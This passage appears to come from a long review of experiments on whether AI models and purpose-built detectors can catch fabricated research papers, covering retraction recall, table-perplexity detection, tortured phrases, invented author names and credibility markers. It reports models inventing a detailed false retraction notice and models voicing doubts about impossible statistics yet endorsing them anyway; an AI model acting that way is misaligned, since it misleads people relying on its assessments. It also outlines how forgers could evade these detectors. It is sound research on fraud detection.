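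No one seems to have published a repeat of *BadScientist* with models from late 2026. OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and newer models can be much stricter reviewers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models rate 898 real submissions to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Most models overrated the weaker papers. On ICLR 2025 submissions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.81 points above the human reviewers on average, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 points below them. Models varied as widely in late 2025. At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, human experts also scored 79 of the submissions. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73.

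*BadScientist* set its acceptance threshold so that the panel accepted a fixed share of real submissions. A model that scored every paper one point lower would therefore get a lower threshold and do no better at rejecting fakes. To accept fewer fakes, a model has to be harsher on fabricated papers than on genuine ones.

### Reviewers with access to code and logs

Models detect flaws much better when they can see records of the research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in papers produced by automated research systems. One was post-hoc selection, in which a system tries many variants and reports only the ones that came out well. The model performed close to chance when it had only the paper, but did significantly better on all four flaws when it also had the code and the logs of every run (p < 10⁻⁷ for each). The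 logs help reveal post-hoc selection because they include the results that the paper leaves out.

*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication in automated research as a mismatch between a paper and its code: either the code does something other than what the paper describes, or running it gives different results. By that definition, no one can identify a fabrication from the paper alone. In *FARS* (2026), the developers of an automated research system had human experts review its papers and audited the source files behind them, because current automated reviewers "are not designed to detect these issues".

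The files can also show that an apparent fabrication is something less serious. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines a benchmark in which a language model audited 135 submissions by AI research agents and passed only 21. Most failures were mismatches between the write-up and the work, though commentators tend to describe them as invented data. Checks for overt cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code, almost never found anything. The agent may have computed an unsupported number in a different experiment from the one cited in the paper, and a reader without the files cannot tell that number from an invented one.

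Logs are useful in these studies because the research system produced them automatically. A dishonest human author could forge logs, as they could simulate data, but would then have more material to keep consistent.

A model with access to a paper's code can still make mistakes about the outside world. Jiang and colleagues submitted *BadScientist* to the Agents4Science conference, where it won a best paper award, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, audited the code. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rated the submission as high risk, in part because it did not include the experimental results, which was a sound reason. Another reason given was that "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" were not real models in OpenAI's public API. All four were, and the conference was using GPT-5 as a reviewer. Claude Code had apparently relied on memory and treated a gap in its knowledge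 as a warning sign about the paper.

### Tests on retracted papers

Retracted papers can be used to test models on real documents, though many retractions have nothing to do with fabrication. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 articles that had drawn heavy attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the team gave GPT-4o mini, without search, the title and abstract of each article and asked it to rate the research quality on the scale the UK uses to assess its universities. They repeated this 30 times per article.

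None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the articles scored between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The training cutoff explains little of this, since the first serious concerns about all but eight of the articles predated it. For two further articles, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the model gave these much lower average scores of 1.01 and 1.13.

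The team also took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were at least partly positive, and the model called a claim false only seven times. One claim was that a certain species was the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of that species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012.

A model asked to rate an article's quality may not mention a retraction even if it can recall it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models running offline directly about retractions. He used 161 of the same articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Using all three together would have helped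 only slightly because they tended to recognise the same articles. For 125 of the 161, all three answered that there had been no retraction.

False alarms were rare in this test. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from the publisher MDPI that had not been retracted, and 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%) falsely claimed a retraction. A model's claim that an article was retracted is therefore fairly strong evidence, at least for ordinary articles, but its explanation is much weaker evidence. The models often gave the wrong reason for a real retraction, and in one false alarm a model wrote a full retraction notice that named the wrong journal and described plagiarism that had never happened.

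When asked instead whether the MDPI articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the models reported errors in nearly all of them. Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and GPT-OSS did so in at least 89% of the articles from six of the eight journals. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and judged the alleged error plausible and substantial in only two. An offline model's report of a serious flaw is therefore almost no reason to doubt a paper, since the model would report one in nearly any paper.

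Models may also judge a paper by its author's record. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an October 2025 study in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The chatbots were evidently responding partly to his name, which could not help them distinguish his retracted papers from his others. Some of them, including Microsoft's Copilot, can search the web, and searching for each title would have settled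 most of the cases.

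## Experiments on traces left in the text: tables, phrasing and author names

The reviewers in those experiments were general-purpose models with no specific training in spotting fakes. Other researchers have built methods that each look for one kind of trace, such as odd numbers in a table, a mangled technical term or an author name that chatbots often invent. Some of these methods separate fabricated papers from genuine ones very well in tests. But most of the traces show how someone produced the text, and honest authors may produce theirs in the same way.

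### Predictable tables with unpredictable numbers

*TAB-AUDIT*, from March 2026, tests whether a paper's tables can reveal that its results are invented. A team at Monash University built a benchmark called FabTab from 1,173 AI-generated papers and 1,215 human-written ones, all reporting experiments in language processing. The human papers had appeared online within the month before collection. To make each fake, a program chose a group of recent papers on one topic and gave a model their abstracts and a template with results tables. The model then wrote a complete paper without running any experiments. The team used the 976 fakes written by GPT-4o to train and test a detector, and the 197 written by GPT-5.2 only to test it on a newer model's work.

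People found it hard to tell fake tables from real ones. Three computer science doctoral students judged 25 of each and achieved an AUROC of 0.66. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The detector relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text token by token and assigns each token a probability, given the ones before it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

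perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The team reasoned that a model can easily imitate a table's layout, since many papers use the same headings and benchmark names, but that it would struggle to imitate numbers from real measurements. The program measures this gap in five steps:

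1. It copies the table's title, headings and row labels, with a placeholder for each number.
2. It makes a second copy containing only the numbers, split into digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".
3. A separate language model, such as the much older GPT-2, calculates the perplexity of each copy.
4. The program subtracts the layout's perplexity from that of the digits and shrinks the difference d to sign(d) × log(1 + |d|), which limits the influence of extreme values.
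5. It takes the median over all the tables in the paper.

For example, if the layout has a perplexity of 8 and the digits 30, the difference is 22 and the score is log 23, or 3.1. If the digits had a perplexity of 12 instead, the score would be log 5, or 1.6. The team calls this score the within-table mismatch and expects it to be higher in fabricated papers.

The full detector also uses the perplexities themselves, the shape of the tables (such as the number of rows and columns) and simple statistics on the numbers. GPT-4o's tables were tidier than real ones. In 42% of their columns, the numbers only rose or only fell from top to bottom, compared with 19% in real tables. Real tables more often had rows in which one number was the difference between two others (50% against 24%), for example when a paper lists an old score, a new score and the gain.

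The table below shows how well different versions of the detector worked, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of human papers. Binoculars and DetectGPT are general methods for detecting machine-written prose, which the team adapted to tables.

| Evidence used | AUROC, GPT-4o fakes | GPT-4o fakes flagged | AUROC, GPT-5.2 fakes | GPT-5.2 fakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.987 | 93% | 0.883 | 22% |
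| Perplexities and mismatch | 0.884 | 37% | 0.855 | 17% |
| Table shape alone | 0.963 | 85% | – | – |
| Mismatch alone | 0.637 | 14% | – | – |
| Binoculars | 0.683 | 39% | – | – |
| DetectGPT method | 0.397 | 2% | – | – |

The actual false positive rates were between 4% and 8%, except for Binoculars (11%) and the DetectGPT method (2%).

*TAB-AUDIT* presents the mismatch as the key feature, but the detailed results don't support this. With GPT-2 as the predictor, the perplexity of the digits alone gave an AUROC of 0.890 and that of the layout alone gave 0.850, so subtracting one from the other discarded most of the information. Other predictors raised the mismatch's AUROC to 0.76 and 0.79, still far below the 0.963 for table shape. All the fakes came from one template, so the detector may largely have learned what tables GPT-4o produces from that template. An honest author who had a model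 lay out real results might end up with similar tables. FabTab contains no such papers, and none in which a person invented the numbers, so it cannot show whether the detector responds to fabrication or to AI authorship.

The detector also did much worse on fakes from the newer model, GPT-5.2. A flag multiplied the odds that a paper was fabricated by 17 when the fakes came from GPT-4o, but only by 4 when they came from GPT-5.2. If 1% of papers were fabricated, about 15% of flagged papers would be fakes in the first case and 4% in the second. The team also trained a simpler version on fakes from another model, Qwen2.5, and used a Qwen model as the predictor. In one test, this version caught every GPT-4o fake but only 15% of the GPT-5.2 fakes.

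The team also ran the full detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and it flagged 17. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. Its false positive rate on these papers must therefore have been lower, and all 17 flags could be false alarms. But the detector would have missed most fakes written by a model like GPT-5.2, so the proceedings could still contain some.

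A forger who knows about the detector can copy a table layout from a published paper and ask a language model for uneven results. The forger could also simulate individual runs of an experiment and average them, which would produce less tidy numbers, and the differences between those numbers would be arithmetically consistent.

### A detector that looks up the authors

In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 biomedical articles, about a quarter of them retracted. They counted every retracted article as fraudulent, including any that journals had withdrawn for honest errors.

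The model receives each paper's title and abstract, but not the rest of its text, along with the authors, their affiliations and the journal. The team also looked up each author's h-index (the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each), each institution's average citations per paper and the journal's rank by impact factor. The model receives these three measures as labels from "very low" to "very high", or "null" if the database has no entry.

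All three of the system's modes use these labels, so none makes a closed-book judgement. The simplest mode, which retrieves nothing else, had an average F1 of 75.3% over five test sets. The second also retrieves the five most similar legitimate articles from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and scored 76.8%. In the third, one model generates arguments for the article, another generates arguments against it, and a third gives the verdict. This mode also scored 75.3%. The best conventional classifier scored 72.2%, and an instruction-following Llama model of the same size scored 36.6% without this training. Removing the reputation labels lowered F1 on a validation set from 69.5% to 59.8%, a much larger effect than that of retrieving similar articles.

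In one of the test sets, 22% of the articles were retracted, and the simplest mode had an F1 of 70.7% and a recall of 84.8%. Those figures imply a precision of about 61% and a false positive rate of about 16%. At the same recall and false positive rate, if 1% of articles were fraudulent, only about 5% of the flagged articles would be fraudulent.

The team asked three experienced doctors to assess some of the verdicts. Their comments included an objection to discrediting an author "simply because they have a low H factor" and a description of one flagged article as merely a badly written abstract. In one of the team's own examples, the model was given the journal's name, *Evidence-Based Complementary and Alternative Medicine*, but no rank. It predicted fraud and criticized the article because the journal was "not specified". The model's explanations are also weak evidence because it learned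 from arguments written by a larger model, which the team had told which articles were retracted and asked to argue that they deserved it.

Forgers can improve their reputation labels by adding a famous professor or hospital to the title page. The model did worse on articles by prestigious authors and institutions, and about a third of the retracted articles in that test set had a top-ranked author, institution or journal. Reputation labels also count against honest newcomers, who can do nothing about a low h-index.

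### Tortured phrases

Some traces are single phrases that a text search can find. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) reported finding published papers that contained "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" instead of "signal to noise". They suspected paraphrasing software, which authors can use to get copied text past a plagiarism check. They searched for 30 such phrases and found the most in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

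Tortured phrases are strong evidence because experts almost never write them. According to CNRS News, at least 98% of papers with two or more are confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment. A single phrase is weaker evidence, since one like "enormous information" can be an ordinary expression. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* points out that the phrases do not come from writing English as a second language. The paper also predicts that the screening software will flag it for quoting so many of these phrases, and that the person who checks the result will clear it.

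Tortured phrases are evidence of copying, but a paper with copied text isn't necessarily fabricated. The text may describe a real study, or the author may have used it to pad a paper about something else. But Cabanac and colleagues found citations of non-existent works and reused images in some of the articles they examined, so a tortured phrase is a good reason to check the rest of the paper.

The screening software searches for known phrases from a list that has grown to more than 7,000, according to Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Adding to the list is slow because experts have to read the articles, as *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) explains. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) tried using language models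 to find new phrases. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test set, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were false alarms.

A forger can avoid the problem by using a current language model, which can reword a paragraph without changing its technical terms. The screening results are also public, so a forger can learn which phrases to remove.

### Authors who do not exist

Language models also leave a trace when they invent people, because they often reuse the same names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, using 30 prompts for a single expert and, for most versions, another 30 for a pair. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers about a single expert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The most common GPT name, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23%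 of any GPT version's answers.

Claude often paired the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Brzozowski and Chung describe such pairings as far more common than chance, but the difference is small for Claude Sonnet 4. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so the two would appear together in 18% if the model chose them independently. They appeared together in 23%, or seven of 30 answers. The evidence is stronger for the nine Claude versions combined, where the two names appeared together in 26 answers, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

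Brzozowski and Chung then looked for the names in academic databases. They searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can get a real DOI, for two journal titles they had seen alongside the invented authors. Neither journal appears in Crossref's records. They found 1,655 suspect records with claimed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

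Searching for her name alone would therefore have found fewer than 5% of the records. Liam Chen came second with 74 papers, but neither his name nor the other frequent ones had stood out in the tests of the models. The strongest evidence, that the journals do not exist and the dates are false, came from outside records. Brzozowski and Chung did not investigate the research described in each paper. But listed authors who do not exist can't have done that research, so an invented author is more direct evidence of fabrication than a tortured phrase.

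Some real people are named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen. For the cases they describe in detail, Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with the right name, field and affiliation and found nobody, though they accept that a few of the names may belong to real researchers. A model without search cannot make that check, and if it treated the name as proof of fabrication, it would accuse real people.

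The names are already becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Elena Vasquez in only 6% of its answers about a single expert and never paired her with Marcus Chen. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes a company that sold supposedly human-written medical research and listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder, then removed her from its website after he reported on the company. Brzozowski told Maiberg that the link between a name and a particular model may not last, because text containing these names is now entering the training data of other models. A forger can also type in a different name.

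### Detecting AI authorship

Language models used to be poor at recognising machine-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., late 2026) found that the newest ones match specialised detectors. Each model read a single text, without search or other tools, and judged whether its prose and its ideas each came from a person or an AI. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and misjudged the prose of only one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o (2024) made both judgments correctly for 27% of texts, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%.

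These closed-book judgements are far more accurate than the judgements of fabrication in *BadScientist*. The gap is partly due to newer models, but authorship is also easier to judge from the text, because a writer's habits affect every sentence while invented data may leave no trace.

Even a perfect detector of AI-assisted writing would be of little use for identifying fraud, because Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of such writing by the end of 2025. If every fabricated paper showed these signs, the likelihood ratio would be about 1/0.89, or 1.12, so a flag would raise a 1% probability of fabrication to only 1.1%. For 2025 as a whole, the detector would have flagged about 37% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% of papers from other countries. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026),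 an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship.

A detector that flagged only text written entirely by AI would produce stronger evidence, since many authors use AI for only part of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of 255-word passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. However, such a detector would still flag an honest author who had a model write up real results, and would miss a forger who wrote everything without AI.

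Identifying who supplied the ideas does not solve this problem. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the person with the ideas in 99% of texts, so it can often recognise a human author who used AI only for the writing. But Desai and colleagues define ideas as what the author decided to say, which covers the claims and their organisation but not whether the data are real. Under this definition, someone who invents a clinical trial and has a model write it up has supplied the ideas. An automated system that designs, runs and writes up a real experiment would count as an AI author of both ideas and prose.

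The newest models can also often name the person who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and named at least one author of 46% of a set of recent language-processing papers. A model might therefore detect that a paper published under a well-known professor's name does not read like the professor's work, though Desai and colleagues did not test this. This ability would help less with obscure authors, since Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

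A false date may help a forger hide AI authorship. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because it seemed to predate language models. When it made that argument about AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. The same mistake could hide AI authorship in the backdated papers on Zenodo. But dates rarely decided the verdict. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of the leading models' answers to each question, no more than repeating the question did.

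Rewriting a model's text by hand hides its origin better. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, the leading commercial models classified the prose as human-written at least 96% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 still traced the ideas to an AI in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. Rewriting a whole paper takes time, which would be a bigger obstacle for a paper mill than for someone forging a single paper.

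## Experiments on which credibility markers models trust

Credibility markers are features that a forger adds on purpose, unlike tidy tables and recurring names, which are accidents that a careful forger removes. In 2026, several teams measured how well these markers work by changing how a claim was presented and recording how much more a model then relied on it. They used short claims instead of complete papers, which makes it easier to see which marker caused a change but doesn't show how the effects add up over a whole manuscript.

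### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley published the most detailed of these experiments in June 2026. They put the retention claim discussed earlier, with its far too narrow interval, into a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity: a senior colleague, an outside institution such as a bank, an analyst, and a third party such as a customer. The model reads the chat and gives one estimate. Some chats are about customer retention, others about the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease in a county. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4, the newest, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

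The analyst presented the same number in six ways. In the retention chat they looked like this:

| Presentation | What the analyst's message contains |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A model of customer losses gives about 75% retention |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, corrected for multiple comparisons |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% interval from 72% to 78% |
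| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval from 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Misplaced jargon, no statistics | Technical terms that do not suit the task, such as "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Misplaced jargon with statistics | The same, with an R² of 0.89 |

The flaws in the other two chats are harder to spot. In the advertising chat, the analyst runs an experiment across 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley consider this impossible because there are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of those splits that would give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The real split is always among them, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message contains no mention of a permutation test or an even split, and a reader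 who assumed a different test would have no reason to object.

In the disease chat, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley argue that measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75. But they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so the limit cannot be strict, and 0.97 is implausible but not impossible.

To measure how far a model follows the analyst, they use the Source Preference Index:

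index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. Suppose the analyst gives 75% and the others give 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model's estimate is 70%, the index is (70 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 24/29, or 0.83. An index of 0 means that the estimate matches the consensus, and 1 means that it matches the analyst's number. Weighting all four sources equally would give an estimate of 53.25% and an index of 0.25, so a higher index means that the analyst's number had more than equal weight.

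### How much an impossible statistic adds

Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. Every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of its reviews. Five of the six identified the excessive correlation in 75% to 97% of theirs, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The models rarely identified the p-value flaw. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 23% of its reviews, and two models never did. The models also criticised every valid claim, so an objection alone did not indicate a flaw. These rates count only reviews that identified the planted flaw.

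In the chat, the same flaws hurt the analyst's credibility much less. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a sound description of the method alone moved the estimate most of the way toward the analyst's number. Valid statistics moved it further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional shift. Misplaced jargon had almost no more influence than a bare claim.

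A precise number might have anchored the models' own estimates, so Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they found most credible, without asking for a number. The models picked the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst cited impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. One model, OLMo, also picked the analyst 78% of the time when the analyst used misplaced jargon.

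The 74% figure is an average over chats in which the models behaved very differently. For each chat, Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, this time averaging over all patterns of agreement and disagreement. The table shows the shares for the retention chat, where the flaw was easiest to see.

| Model | Sound method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
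|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

With Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the analyst had about the same influence when citing the impossible interval as when citing no statistics. In the other two chats, the flawed statistics influenced all six models at least as much as the valid ones did. This is understandable, because a smaller p-value or a higher correlation normally does make a result stronger, and few readers would have recognised that these were too good to be true.

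So models give fabricated and valid statistics the same weight mainly when the flaws are hard to see. Even in the retention chat, though, the models could have been more wary. An author who reports an impossible interval may have invented the 2,400 accounts too, so a careful reader would trust such a message less than one with no statistics. Opus 4.5 showed some of this wariness when asked about credibility, naming the analyst as the least trustworthy source in 31% of retention chats with the impossible interval and in none with the valid one.

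Two other markers hardly mattered. Adding a hint of a conflict of interest raised the index by 0.018 on average, and presenting the senior colleague as someone about to brief the other partners left it unchanged. By comparison, adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised it by 0.445 when the analyst appeared alone. But the hints of conflict were indirect. In one, the analyst mentions having built the same model when first proposing the company as an investment, and the language models may not have treated that as a reason for doubt.

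### Doubts that did not change the estimate

Most of these models write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a reasoning trace. Pradhan and Goley had another model check whether each trace contained doubts about the impossible statistic, and whether it endorsed the analyst anyway. They left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because OpenAI does not release its traces.

In the retention chat, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its traces and still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. The corresponding figures were 24% and 77% for Haiku 4.5, and 15% and 65% for Opus 4.5. In one case, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%, with an interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" and wrote that "something seems off". It still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%, which corresponds to an index between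 0.82 and 0.91. Qwen handled a similar doubt by "assuming it's correct". In the advertising and disease chats, no model questioned the statistic in more than about 6% of its traces.

These percentages are approximate. One of the researchers labelled 100 traces by hand, and these labels agreed only moderately with the automatic ones on whether the model questioned the statistic. The researcher found doubts in 24 traces and the automatic judge in 21, but both found them in only 13.

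The difference between the results for the lone claim and the chat also has two possible causes. The chat added three other sources, but it also changed the task from reviewing a claim for statistical problems to estimating a quantity. A new task also changed how o3 behaved in *BadScientist*. If the change of task explains the difference, telling the models to check the numbers in the chat should make them vigilant again.

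### What three warnings achieved

Pradhan and Goley tried three such instructions. The first told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. The second told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third told it to give less weight to any source that failed a checklist of the kinds of flaw they had planted: precision that does not fit the sample size, correlations above known limits, and methods that do not suit the study. They describe the checklist as deliberately unrealistic, because nobody evaluating a real source knows in advance what is wrong with it.

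The general warning hardly helped. The checklist made most models rely less on impossible statistics, but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist made models more sceptical in general instead of more selective about what they doubted. The table gives the index with and without the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Impossible, no warning | Valid, no warning | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
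|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The checklist failed to make any model rely less on the impossible statistics without also changing its reliance on the valid ones. But the gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28, so "blanket scepticism" is too harsh a description. GPT-5.4 came close to selective doubt, cutting its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. Oddly, the three weaker models relied on the analyst more in most cases, perhaps because the checklist drew attention to the only source with any statistics to check.

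The second warning better reflects ordinary use because it does not name the flaws. It widened the gap substantially only for Opus 4.5, from 0.01 to 0.20. A user who asks a strong model to check whether the numbers add up can therefore expect some help, but also more doubt about honest sources.

### What the models represent internally

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the numbers a model computes internally while processing it. Pradhan and Goley used probes on Qwen and OLMo, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They trained each probe on one chat subject and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by memorising particular words. They scored it by AUC, which is the same measure as the table detector's AUROC. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

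A probe for distinguishing sound methods from misplaced jargon transferred well, with an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones was near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. The models seem to have a general representation of whether a method suits its subject, but not of whether statistics are possible. This fits their behaviour, since they discounted misplaced jargon but mostly accepted impossible statistics.

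A model can contain information that does not affect its answer. To test whether Qwen's did, Pradhan and Goley scrambled its internal representation of the analyst's wording, then restored it layer by layer to see where the estimate recovered. The wording had a large effect when the analyst appeared alone. Valid and impossible statistics produced almost identical recovery curves, which suggests that Qwen processed them in the same way.

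Probes for impossible statistics separated the valid and impossible versions much better when the claim appeared alone, outside the chat, scoring 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley take this as a sign that the models encode validity and that the chat suppresses it, but the evidence for that is weaker. Their score counts a perfectly wrong ranking as perfect separation. A probe trained on the disease claims ranked every impossible retention claim below every valid one, the opposite of what a probe that detected impossibility in general would do. The valid and impossible messages also differ by only a few characters, so a probe may be detecting long decimals or many zeros.

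Later training did little to fix the problem. Pradhan and Goley compared versions of OLMo from four stages of post-training, which follows the initial training on text. The difference in the index between sound methods and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest that models get little practice at spotting impossible numbers because published statistics are almost always consistent. This is doubtful, because Brown and Heathers found an impossible mean in about half of the psychology articles they could test. A more likely reason is that the training text contains many impossible numbers but almost none are marked as wrong.

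### When only the named source changes

The analyst experiment changed the message and kept the source the same, whereas *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) varied the source of equally plausible claims. Each of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received two tables about an invented person, place or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose one answer. Because everything was fictional, the model could not use remembered facts to choose.

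The team first measured the probability of each answer without any sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. If naming a government agency raises the probability of its answer from 50% to 60%, the model has a preference of 10 percentage points. All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title had only a slight effect.

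A model that relies on such a name without a search is relying on a marker that takes no effort to forge. Schuster and colleagues tested no universities or hospitals, and their models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their tables also gave the models only the source to judge by. Pradhan and Goley's chat also included descriptions of data and methods, which may explain why the senior colleague's status made no difference there.

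Repetition mattered more than the source. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over a single table from a government agency. The repetition shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although the second copy contained no new information. When the two copies came from different users, the shift was 34 points. But when a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people named as its source.

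Schuster and colleagues also found that a warning helped only partly. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original order of preference. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. In one comparison, this combination cut the effect of repetition by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

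The models had no prior knowledge of the invented facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that the models could answer, and kept only those that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. The model was then shown misleading text attributed to one of three groups of sources: friends or popular media, blogs, or academic papers and famous news outlets. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell further when the text was attributed to more authoritative sources. The drop was also larger for facts whose background the model knew less well.

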